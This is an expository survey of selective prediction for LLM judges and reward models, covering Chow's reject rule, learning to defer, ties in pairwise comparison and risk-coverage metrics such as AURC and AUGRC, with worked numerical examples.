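# Selective prediction and risk-coverage tradeoffs for AI judges and reward models

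## What it means for a judge or reward model to abstain

Selective prediction lets a machine learning model decline to answer. The model gives each prediction a confidence score and abstains, returning nothing, when the score falls below a threshold. The aim is to lower the error rate by withholding doubtful predictions while still answering as many cases as possible. The idea was about 60 years old when *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep networks that classify images. Researchers have since applied it to AI systems that grade other AI systems: LLM judges, which return verdicts, and reward models, which return scores.

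### Judges, reward models and the uses of their verdicts

An LLM judge is a large language model that developers prompt, or sometimes train, to give a verdict on another model's output. The prompt usually contains grading instructions, a user's question and one or two answers to it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces an influential judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The judge must give a short explanation and then one of three codes, which mean that the first answer is better, the second is better, or the two tie, with no code for "cannot tell".

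A reward model also evaluates answers, but its output is a number. Developers usually build one by adding a small output layer to a language model, which turns a prompt and an answer into a single score. They train it on pairs of answers in which a person, or now often an LLM judge, has marked the better one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave an early demonstration. People compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and a second program learned to act in ways that earned high predicted reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of that program's interactions with its environment, and the reward model replaced their feedback on the rest.

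Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the pairs.

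The Bradley-Terry objective depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Because both answers in a training pair normally belong to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would fit the data equally well. An answer that scores 4 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and its downstream effects, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute value. By contrast, *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), which covers reward models for generated images, lists as an advantage that such models give absolute assessments suitable for thresholds and filters. Such assessments are convenient, but a threshold across prompts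 needs a common zero point, which the Bradley-Terry objective does not supply by itself and which has to come from labelled examples or some other source.

Scoring one answer and comparing two are thus different tasks, and both judges and reward models exist in either form. A system that scores answers singly can rank any number of candidates, or rate one with no rival in sight. A system that compares needs a second answer, but it sees both at once and can attend to what separates them. (Some papers call LLM judges "generative reward models", because they write their assessment out in words.)

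*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes judges that decide which outputs to suppress, or estimate how often a model's outputs are toxic or how often one model beats another. Developers also use judges to label training data and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage in which a model's parameters shift towards whatever scores well. Errors in their verdicts affect all of these uses. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) lists reward judges that push the trained model towards long-winded answers, leaderboard comparisons between close rivals that flip when the judge favours whichever answer comes first, and annotation pipelines that pass on a judge's preference for its own style. Increasingly, judges review the work of AI agents, which act over many steps. *Agency as a New Organizing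 Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) observes that one supervisor cannot check every decision of a fleet of continuously running agents, so human attention has to be rationed.

### What a forced verdict hides

Many evaluation pipelines require a verdict for every item. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), when a judge declined to answer or broke the required format, it was made to generate again, up to four times, until it gave a readable result. One experiment in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) bypasses the written answer and takes whichever of the tokens "A" and "B" the judge gives the higher probability at the point where the verdict would appear. Requiring a verdict avoids missing votes, which make judges hard to compare, and the two ways of reading the verdict agreed on about 97% of judgments. But the results then don't distinguish a preference of 51 to 49 from one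 of 99 to 1.

A judge that never abstains doesn't show the user which of its verdicts may be wrong. Suppose a judge is right 88% of the time on a labelled sample. On 1,000 new comparisons, the user can expect about 120 wrong verdicts but doesn't know which they are. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports this problem in medical grading. The two automated raters closest to the physicians' reference never abstained, so a wrong label from either gave no signal that a physician should review it.

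Forcing a choice also discards information about the question. A rater who thinks both "yes" and "no" are reasonable must pick one, and the recorded answer looks the same as one from a rater with no doubts. Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. They found that the judge chosen by the customary check against forced human labels performed 34% worse than the one chosen by their method, which allows for several reasonable ratings.

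### The selective judge

A selective judge has two parts, a verdict function and an acceptance rule. In the notation of Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, $f(x)$ is the verdict on item $x$, $c(x)$ is a confidence score between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is a threshold:

$$(f,c)(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } c(x) \ge \lambda,\\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for abstention. Badshah and colleagues write the same rule with an uncertainty score and accept the verdict when that score is low enough. The rule also applies to a reward model, where the verdict is the answer with the higher score and a natural confidence score is the Bradley-Terry probability of that answer. It is useful to separate the verdict from the confidence score because a developer can replace the confidence score without changing any verdicts, and doing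 so may make the selective judge much better or worse.

Three quantities describe how such a judge performs. Coverage is the share of items on which it returns a verdict, $P(c(x) \ge \lambda)$. Selective risk is the error rate among accepted verdicts, $P(f \text{ wrong} \mid c(x) \ge \lambda)$. Joint risk is the share of all items that are both accepted and wrong, $P(f \text{ wrong and } c(x) \ge \lambda)$, which equals selective risk multiplied by coverage. Badshah and colleagues call selective risk the false discovery rate. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls joint risk "generalized risk". An error here is a mismatch with a reference label, which for Jung and colleagues is the preference of the majority of human annotators.

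Suppose a judge accepts 700 of 1,000 comparisons and gets 35 of those wrong. Its coverage is 70% (700/1,000), its selective risk is 5% (35/700), and its joint risk is 3.5% (35/1,000). If the same judge would have made 120 errors when forced to answer all 1,000, abstaining avoided 85 of them.

| Policy | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Coverage | Selective risk | Joint risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
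| Verdict on every item | 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 12% | 12% |
| Withhold 300 at random | 700 | about 84 | 70% | 12% | 8.4% |
| Withhold the 300 least confident | 700 | 35 | 70% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Withhold everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 0% |

The row for random withholding shows why joint risk alone can mislead. Joint risk falls from 12% to 8.4% even though random withholding does nothing to identify the judge's errors, and selective risk does not change. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out the same problem for language models that answer questions. The confidence score is useful only because it separates items with more errors from items with fewer. When items are withheld by confidence score, 85 of the 120 errors are among the 300 withheld items, an error rate of 28%, compared with 5% among the accepted items.

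A person who relies on one accepted verdict needs the selective risk, while someone who wants to know how many undetected errors a system lets through per 1,000 items needs the joint risk. Traub and colleagues argue that joint risk is also the right quantity for comparing systems across all thresholds. Neither risk accounts for what happens to the 300 withheld items. If they go to another decision maker, the output of the whole system is what counts, according to *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026). A stronger judge that errs on 10% of them would add 30 errors to the 35 among the accepted verdicts, for a system error rate of 6.5%. Raising the threshold usually lowers selective risk and either reduces coverage or leaves it unchanged, so the best setting depends on how harmful an abstention is relative to an error.

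### Ties, low scores and refusals

A judge that declares a tie makes a claim that two answers are about equally good, which can be wrong, whereas a judge that abstains makes no claim about them. In the data collection by Christiano and colleagues, people comparing clips could mark two as equally good or report that they were unable to compare them. An "equally good" pair entered the database with a label split 50/50, which under the Bradley-Terry model moves the two scores closer together. Pairs that people could not compare were left out of the database, so they had no effect on the scores.

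It can be hard to tell whether a judge's tie is an abstention, because ties often come from a coarse scale. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers. When it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, since the model used only about 20 different values. When it saw both answers together and could choose either one or a tie, it chose a tie for 3.9% of the pairs. On the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, direct comparison produced a winner 97.9% of the time, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Landesberg describes the score ties as a way of abstaining, but this stretches the term, because the model could tell most of these answers apart and no confidence threshold produced the ties.

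How ties are counted also affects a judge's reported accuracy, especially on data with many ties. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* treats an exact tie as a choice of the answer that people rejected, so it counts as an error. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, give half credit when a reward model scores two answers equally. Badshah and colleagues drop the pairs that people called ties.

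*Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) studied fact-checking judges that could label a claim as supported, refuted, subject to conflicting evidence, or lacking enough evidence. The last two labels commit to neither side, but they are still findings about the evidence. The paper distinguishes them from "no-commit", a state in which a separate controller withholds the judge's verdict. Four judges picked a side on 21.3% to 48.0% of the 150 claims that the benchmark labeled "conflicting", even though the prompt described that label in detail. On the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, which also had that label, a panel of three judges returned "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, so a confidence threshold of 0.9 would have let the verdict through.

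A low score from a reward model is also a judgment, and in reinforcement learning it makes similar answers rarer. An abstention provides no such training signal, so the designer of the training run has to decide what replaces the missing reward. Two nearly equal scores are harder to interpret. They give a Bradley-Terry probability close to 50%, which may mean that the answers are about equally good or that the reward model has learned nothing useful about the subject, and the score gap alone can't distinguish these cases.

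"Abstention" can also refer to the behaviour of the system being judged, even when the judge itself never abstains. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents hold back from actions they should not take, an LLM judge labels every response according to whether the agent abstained. The judge disagreed with the majority of three human annotators on 4 of 200 responses. For *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,220 pairs of answers to legal questions. Where the retrieved documents lacked the evidence for an answer, the preferred response was the one that declined to give one. A reward model trained on such pairs may learn to reward "the context is insufficient", but it still scores every response, so its coverage is 100%, and the training does not help it flag the pairs it is likely to misjudge.

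### Abstention as a test of an overseer

Researchers have proposed abstention as a better basis than average accuracy for trusting an overseer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes scalable oversight as the search for ways that weaker but trustworthy systems can supervise stronger ones. Trust is hard to establish because people cannot recheck everything such an overseer approves. They need to know when its approval is reliable. Jung and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should accept a judge's verdict only where its confidence indicates that people would agree. Auditors can test this by labeling a sample of items and checking whether the judge's errors are concentrated among those on which it abstained. A judge can fail this test despite being accurate overall. Li and colleagues found that 25% to 41% of GPT-6's errors in comparing answers came with a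 stated confidence of 0.9 or more, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted them. Frequent abstention also proves little, as the study of clinical raters notes, unless the judge would have got the withheld items wrong.

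## Chow's rule: when abstaining costs less than guessing

A selective judge needs a threshold, and the oldest way to choose one starts from the penalty for abstaining. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation and later at IBM, developed this method for machines that read printed characters, in papers from 1957 and 1970. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. The machine in the 1957 paper read magnetic-ink numerals on documents such as cheques. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, and undetected errors were usually the designer's most serious worry. The machine could therefore reject a character and leave it for a second scan or a human inspector.

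### Deriving the rule

Suppose that a correct verdict has a loss of 0, a wrong verdict has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of $c$, which is different from the confidence score $c(x)$ of the previous section. Only the relative losses matter. If a wrong verdict does 5 dollars of damage and an abstention requires a human label that costs 50 cents, then $c$ is 0.1. Suppose also that the designer knows $P(y \mid x)$, the true probability of each possible label $y$ for item $x$.

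Combes and Ferrie (2015), in *Cost of postselection in decision theory*, derive the rule for physicists who discard some of their measurements. The argument has four steps:

1. A verdict $y$ on item $x$ is wrong with probability $1 - P(y \mid x)$, so that is also its expected cost.
2. The cheapest verdict is the most probable label. If its probability is $p(x)$, its expected cost is $1 - p(x)$.
3. Abstaining costs $c$, whatever the true label turns out to be.
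4. Answering is therefore at least as cheap as abstaining when $1 - p(x) \le c$.

Rearranging the last inequality gives Chow's rule:

$$\text{answer if } p(x) \ge 1 - c, \qquad \text{otherwise abstain.}$$

The choice to abstain or guess on one item doesn't affect the cost of any other, so a rule that minimizes the cost of every item also minimizes the average cost.

Suppose a judge compares two answers, and a wrong verdict has a loss of 1, while abstaining and getting a correct human label has a loss of 0.1. The judge should answer only when its verdict is at least 90% likely to be correct. If the better-looking answer has an 85% chance of being preferred, a verdict has an expected loss of 0.15, so the judge should abstain. At 95%, the expected loss is 0.05, so it should answer. A reward model can apply the same rule to its scores if its Bradley-Terry probabilities are accurate. The logistic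 function reaches 0.9 at a score gap of about 2.2, so the model should decide only pairs whose scores differ by at least that much.

With two labels, abstaining can reduce the expected loss only if $c$ is below one half. The more probable label has a probability of at least 50%, so choosing it has an expected loss of at most 0.5. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) point out in *Learning with Rejection* that even a coin flip has an expected loss of no more than 0.5. If the judge may also declare a tie, the most probable of the three labels can have a probability as low as one third, so the limit on $c$ rises to two thirds.

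At the other extreme, Combes and Ferrie show that rejecting everything is an optimal policy when the penalty $c$ for abstaining is zero. A developer who looks only at accuracy on accepted items has in effect set $c$ to zero.

Chow's 1957 paper allows a separate cost for every kind of error, since reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9. Suppose a safety judge's wrong "safe" costs 1, its wrong "unsafe" costs 0.2 and an abstention costs 0.1. If the probability that the output is unsafe is $q$, the expected cost is $q$ for answering "safe" and $0.2(1-q)$ for answering "unsafe". The judge should then answer "safe" when it is at least 90% certain the output is safe ($q \le 0.1$), answer "unsafe" when it is at least 50% certain the output is unsafe ($q \ge 0.5$), and abstain in between.

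### Why each cut in error costs more abstentions

The 1970 paper asks how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more. Chow's error rate $E$ counts errors as a share of all items, so it is the joint risk, and the rejection rate $R$ is one minus coverage. Let $t$ be the cost of abstention, now free to vary, so that the threshold is $1 - t$. If $t$ falls slightly, the judge begins to abstain on a thin slice of items whose top probability lies just above the old threshold. Each of those items had a chance of about $t$ of producing an error. Withholding a share $dR$ of all items thus removes errors amounting to $t\,dR$, which gives

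$$\frac{dE}{dR} = -t.$$

Verdicts at a confidence threshold of 0.5 are wrong half the time, so two abstentions there remove one expected error. Removing one expected error takes ten abstentions at a threshold of 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. The best rule withholds the most doubtful verdicts first, so each further abstention removes fewer expected errors. On a graph of error against rejection rate, the curve therefore falls steeply at first and then flattens.

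In one of Chow's examples, the machine receives a single number drawn from one of two equally likely bell curves of the same width. The table applies Chow's formulas to this example, with the centres of the curves two standard deviations apart.

| Cost of abstention | Threshold | Abstention rate | Joint risk | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 33.4% | 4.5% | 6.8% |
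| 0.1 | 0.90 | 52.1% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 67.5% | 0.7% | 2.1% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 adds about three abstentions for each error it removes. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds seven per error, and from 0.9 to 0.95 adds fourteen.

Chow's rule also limits both selective risk and the abstention rate. Every accepted verdict has an error probability of at most $t$, so selective risk can't exceed $t$, and in the table it is well below. Every withheld item would have had an error probability above $t$. Hellman and Raviv (1970) use this in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* to show that the abstention rate is at most the error rate without abstention divided by $t$. If a judge errs on 12% of items when forced to answer, and $t = 0.2$, it would abstain on no more than 60% of them. The true figure may be much lower, but the bound gives a developer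 a first estimate of how many human labels to plan for.

Chow also concluded from the slope that a designer can add up the slices to get the whole error rate from the rejection rates alone, without checking any verdicts. This is equivalent to averaging $1 - p(x)$ over the accepted items and multiplying by coverage. It saves on labels, which were expensive in 1970 and still are, but the estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities. A judge that reports 95% confidence on every verdict would get an estimated error rate of 5%, however often it was wrong. Chow suggested testing the model by comparing the predicted curve with one measured on labelled data, and revising it if the two disagree.

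### When the human also makes mistakes

The threshold of 0.9 was calculated for human labels that are always right. Suppose instead that a label costs 0.05 but the annotator errs 15% of the time. An abstention now costs 0.05 for the label plus an expected 0.15 for the annotator's mistakes, or 0.20 in total, so the threshold falls to 0.8. The judge should now return the verdict with an 85% chance of being right, which it should have withheld under the old threshold.

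Leaving the annotator's errors out of $c$ would make the system worse. With $c$ set to 0.05, the threshold would be 0.95, and the judge would defer a comparison it had a 90% chance of getting right to a person with an 85% chance. The expected cost of that comparison would double from 0.10 to 0.20. If the label cost were 0.2 and the annotator erred 30% of the time, $c$ would be 0.5, and a judge choosing between two answers should never defer.

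Researchers call this version of the problem learning to defer. If the label costs $k$ and the second decision maker errs on item $x$ with probability $h(x)$, the judge should answer when

$$1 - p(x) \le k + h(x).$$

*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (Soen, 2025) does the same for a pair of models. When the first model abstains, the objective includes the second model's loss plus any fixed cost of abstaining. Cortes and colleagues also define an abstention cost that can vary by item, although they hold it constant in most of their analysis.

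When $h(x)$ varies, the best policy may be to defer on comparisons where the judge is more confident and answer those where it is less confident, because people and judges may struggle with the same items. Suppose annotators err on 5% of easy comparisons and 40% of hard ones, and a label costs 0.05. On an easy comparison where the judge has an 85% chance of being right, the expected loss is 0.15 for a verdict and 0.10 for deferral, so the judge should defer. On a hard comparison where it has a 60% chance, the expected loss is 0.40 for a verdict and 0.45 for deferral, so it should answer. No single confidence threshold can produce this policy. To find it, a developer has to know where the annotators err as well as where the judge does.

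### Three ways to state the problem

Often nobody can say what an abstention costs relative to an error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give the example of errors and abstentions measured in different physical units. They compare Chow's formulation with two others that don't require specifying this cost.

| Formulation | What the developer fixes | What the rule then optimizes |
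|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | The cost of an abstention | Lowest total cost of errors and abstentions |
| Capped risk | The highest acceptable selective risk | Highest coverage |
| Capped abstention | The lowest acceptable coverage | Lowest selective risk |

Capped risk, which Pietraszek introduced in 2005, suits a developer who has promised a certain reliability, while capped abstention suits a developer with a fixed number of annotator hours. Franc and colleagues say they introduced the formal definition of capped abstention, although Chow had already proved in 1957 which rule makes the fewest errors at a given rejection rate.

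The main result is that all three problems have optimal solutions of the same form. The judge picks the label with the lowest expected loss, which is the most probable label if all errors have the same loss. It accepts this verdict if the probability of error is below a threshold and abstains if the probability is above it. When the two are exactly equal, the judge may have to choose randomly between accepting and abstaining. The problems differ in how they set the threshold.

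Another of Chow's examples shows why randomizing may be necessary. Two classes overlap on 3/8 of items, where the better guess is right with probability 2/3. The class of the other 5/8 is certain. A deterministic threshold can therefore give 62.5% or 100% coverage, but nothing in between. To reach exactly 80%, the machine must accept about 47% of the ambiguous items at random. LLM judges can have the same problem when they reuse a small set of values, as GPT-5 did in Landesberg's experiment.

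A cap on selective risk applies to the average accepted verdict, not to each one. In the table above, a cap of 6.8% leads to a threshold of 0.8, at which the least certain accepted verdict has a 20% chance of being wrong, because much safer verdicts bring the average down. A developer who mistook the cap for a threshold of 0.932 would meet it but would abstain far more often than necessary. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, remark that the best solution under capped risk need not be Chow's rule. This is compatible with the result of Franc and colleagues, since the threshold is determined by the target rather than by a given cost of abstaining, and the solution may also involve randomizing.

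The formulations also differ in what the confidence score must do. With a fixed cost, the developer compares the score with $1 - c$, so the score must be calibrated at that point. Under either cap, the score only has to put the items in the right order. Franc and colleagues call such a score "proper". It can be on any scale, because the developer can find the cut-off from a sample. For capped abstention, the sample doesn't need labels, since covering 80% of items just means accepting the 80% with the highest scores. Setting a threshold for capped risk does require labels, and a threshold that meets the cap on a small labelled sample may exceed it on new items.

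### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's proof assumes that the true probabilities are known, but real systems have only estimates. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best tradeoff between errors and rejections when the estimates contain errors. They proposed using a separate threshold for each class and reported that this worked better for classifying remote-sensing images.

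Separate thresholds can help when a judge is biased towards whichever answer comes first. Suppose it always overstates the probability that the first answer is better by 5 percentage points. A reported 95% for the first answer and a reported 85% for the second then both correspond to a true probability of 90%. A single threshold of 0.9 accepts some verdicts for the first answer that are too risky and rejects some for the second that are safe enough. Thresholds of 0.95 for the first answer and 0.85 for the second restore Chow's rule exactly.

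An estimation error does more harm when it changes the order of the items. If a judge is overconfident by the same amount on both answers, so that a stated 95% always means 90%, the order stays the same and moving the single threshold corrects the rule. The bias towards the first answer changes the order, which a single threshold can't correct. Per-class thresholds can correct errors that depend on the verdict, but not errors that depend on something else, such as the subject or the length of the answers. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) learns per-class thresholds from data, without requiring the user to specify a cost or a cap.

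Charoenphakdee and colleagues avoid estimating the probabilities. They note that such estimates can be unreliable both when a model is too simple for the data and when it is very flexible, as deep networks are. Chow's rule only requires knowing whether the top probability is above a threshold. If abstaining costs 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so top probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. For two classes, they therefore train two classifiers with opposite biases. One chooses the positive label only if its probability exceeds $1-c$, and the other chooses it whenever its probability exceeds $c$. The system returns their label when they agree and abstains when they disagree. For a comparison of two answers, this amounts to using one judge that is reluctant to choose the first answer and another that is reluctant to choose the second.

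This method replaces a hard estimation problem with an easier one, but the classifiers can still put the boundary in the wrong place. The training objective also includes the penalty for abstaining, so a developer who changes the penalty has to train again, whereas with a probability estimate they only have to move the threshold. Cortes and colleagues train two functions together, one that classifies and one that decides when to abstain. They show that when the classifier comes from a restricted family, such as straight lines, the best region for abstaining may not be a band around its decision boundary. In that case, no threshold on the classifier's score can reproduce the region. Later work built this idea into neural networks that learn to abstain.

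### Abstaining on pairs

Unlike Chow's machine, which sorted characters into classes, preference judges compare two answers to the same prompt. In *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank*, Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) adapt capped abstention to pairwise comparisons. They study systems that rank items for a query, such as documents for a search or candidates for a job, and may abstain on the order of any pair. The optimal rule again accepts the pairs with the lowest probability of error until it reaches the required coverage. Mao, Mohri and Zhong earlier analysed a version with a fixed cost per abstention, but Ferrara and colleagues argue that this cost is hard to specify in practice.

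Their method starts from an already trained ranker that gives each item a score, as a reward model does. It turns scores into probabilities with an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties:

$$P(x \succ x') = \frac{e^{s(x)}}{e^{s(x)} + \theta\, e^{s(x')}}, \qquad \theta \ge 1.$$

Swapping $x$ and $x'$ gives the probability of the opposite order, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. When $\theta = 1$, ties have probability zero and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

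Allowing ties changes which pairs are most doubtful. In the ordinary model, two equal scores give a probability of 50% and are the clearest case for abstaining. In MQ2007, one of the test collections, about 72% of pairs are ties, and the formula for $\theta$ then gives about 6.1. Equal scores now give a 72% probability of a tie, which is a fairly confident verdict. The most doubtful pairs have a score gap of about 1.8, where a tie and a win are equally likely. On such data, a reward model without a tie option would abstain on the wrong pairs.

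Ferrara and colleagues tested three confidence scores on four collections of search results, with coverage targets from 99% down to 70%. The scores were the probability of the most likely outcome, its margin over the runner-up, and entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over all outcomes. When the system used the top probability or the margin to decide when to abstain, accuracy on the accepted pairs rose as coverage fell, whereas it stayed flat when the system abstained at random. With Bradley-Terry probabilities, entropy did worse than random abstention.

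The paper attributes entropy's failure to the flat probabilities that the Bradley-Terry model tends to produce. For example, if the three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, the best verdict is wrong half the time. If they have probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, it is wrong 40% of the time, but the entropy is higher, so a system that ranks by entropy would withhold the safer verdict first. If the probabilities had been exact, no score could have beaten the top probability. Yet the margin did best with the Bradley-Terry model, and on the largest collection its lead was significant at coverage targets of 80% and below. This suggests that the estimated probabilities contain errors of the kind that Fumera and colleagues warned about.

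Coverage on new data stayed within about 0.2 percentage points of the target, and the mix of wins, losses and ties among accepted pairs hardly changed. The order of the items in a pair also doesn't affect whether the method abstains. A reward model that scores answers separately always has this symmetry, and its preferences can't be circular. Neither property is guaranteed for an LLM judge that reads both answers together. It may reverse its verdict when the answers change places, or prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. To apply the rule to such a judge, a developer first has to make its verdicts consistent, for instance by averaging its probabilities over both orders.

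Ferrara and colleagues assume that the people who receive the withheld pairs will order them correctly. They acknowledge that this is doubtful and say that learning to defer, in which the human may also be wrong, is unexplored in ranking.

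## Risk-coverage curves and the area under them

A risk-coverage curve plots a judge's selective risk against its coverage as the confidence threshold varies. Researchers can use the curve to compare confidence scores before choosing a threshold. Chow's early graph of error against rejection rate was similar, but it showed joint risk, whereas most recent papers plot selective risk. Researchers still disagree about which of the two risks to average when they reduce a curve to a single number.

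### Building a curve

The evaluator needs a labelled sample of $n$ items. They sort the judge's verdicts from most to least confident, accept the top $k$ for each $k$ from 1 to $n$, and plot the error rate among the accepted verdicts against the coverage $k/n$. If $e_{(i)}$ is 1 when the $i$-th most confident verdict is wrong and 0 when it is right, the selective risk at that point is

$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_{(i)}.$$

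The curve ends on the right, where $k=n$, at the judge's overall error rate, which the confidence score can't affect. It starts on the left with only the most confident verdict, so the risk there is either 0 or 100%. A useful score keeps the curve low in between. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the curve is flat on average at the overall error rate. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of models that identify molecules from mass spectra, uses this flat line as its baseline.

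Suppose two judges each compare 10 pairs of answers and get 2 wrong. If we rank each judge's verdicts from most to least confident, Judge A's errors are at ranks 1 and 10, and Judge B's are at ranks 5 and 6. The ideal ordering would put both errors at ranks 9 and 10.

| Accepted | A: errors | A: selective risk | B: errors | B: selective risk | Ideal: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
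| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33.3% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 1 | 16.7% | 2 | 33.3% | 0% |
| 7 | 1 | 14.3% | 2 | 28.6% | 0% |
| 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 2 | 25% | 0% |
| 9 | 1 | 11.1% | 2 | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | 2 | 20% | 20% |

Judge A's risk starts at 100% and falls all the way to full coverage. Judge B's risk stays at zero up to 40% coverage, jumps to one third, and then falls.

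### Three areas

The area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, is the average selective risk over all coverages:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k.$$

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv proposed the area under the risk-coverage curve in 2018, and it has become the most common summary of a selective classifier. Averaging each column of the table gives an area of 0.303 for judge A, 0.149 for judge B and 0.031 for the ideal ordering.

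Even the ideal ordering has an area above zero, because a judge that accepts everything must accept its own errors. The same researchers therefore defined excess AURC, which subtracts the ideal area for a judge with that error rate:

$$\text{excess AURC} = \text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^{*}.$$

This comes to 0.272 for judge A and 0.118 for judge B. The subtraction was meant to isolate ranking quality, but Traub and colleagues cite later work showing that the result still depends on the judge's accuracy.

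Traub and colleagues propose a third area, AUGRC, which averages joint risk instead. Joint risk is selective risk times coverage, so

$$\text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{k}{n} R_k.$$

AUGRC is the probability that the judge accepts an item and gets it wrong when both the coverage and the item are picked at random. In the example, it depends only on the sum of the running error counts, which is 11 for both judges, so both have an AUGRC of 11/100, or 0.11. The ideal ordering has an AUGRC of 0.03.

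| Ordering | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A (errors at ranks 1 and 10) | 0.303 | 0.272 | 0.11 |
| Judge B (errors at ranks 5 and 6) | 0.149 | 0.118 | 0.11 |
| Random order, on average | 0.200 | 0.169 | 0.11 |
| Ideal order (errors at ranks 9 and 10) | 0.031 | 0 | 0.03 |

Neither judge's confidence is better than random order under AUGRC. Under AURC, judge A's is much worse than random and judge B's is better. The failure AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong verdict has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, leads to the same conclusion as AUGRC here. Each judge has 16 pairs of one wrong and one right verdict, and the wrong verdict has lower confidence in 8 of them, so both judges score 0.5, the value expected from random order.

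Tied scores need a convention. *ShiftGuard* (2026), on image classifiers, and *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) both average the risk over all possible orders within a tied group. The convention can greatly change the result for LLM judges, which often use only a few distinct scores. If judge A gave its first five verdicts the same score, then with this averaging the first five points on its curve would all be 20%. Its AURC would fall from 0.303 to 0.175, even though it made the same errors and its scores gave less information about them.

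### How much should a confident error count?

The areas differ because they give different weights to an error at a given rank. An error at rank $k$ counts towards the selective risk at every coverage from $k/n$ upwards. It adds $1/k$ to the first of these risks, $1/(k+1)$ to the next, and so on, so its total contributions are

$$\text{to AURC: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=k}^{n}\frac{1}{t}, \qquad \text{to AUGRC: } \frac{n-k+1}{n^2}.$$

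*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the same AURC weights for language models. Judge A's error at rank 1 contributes 0.293 of the judge's total AURC of 0.303. In a list of $n$ verdicts, swapping a wrong verdict at rank $k$ with a right one just below it lowers AURC by $1/(nk)$. For a list of 10, that is 0.1 at the top and 0.011 at the bottom. The same swap lowers AUGRC by 0.01 at any rank.

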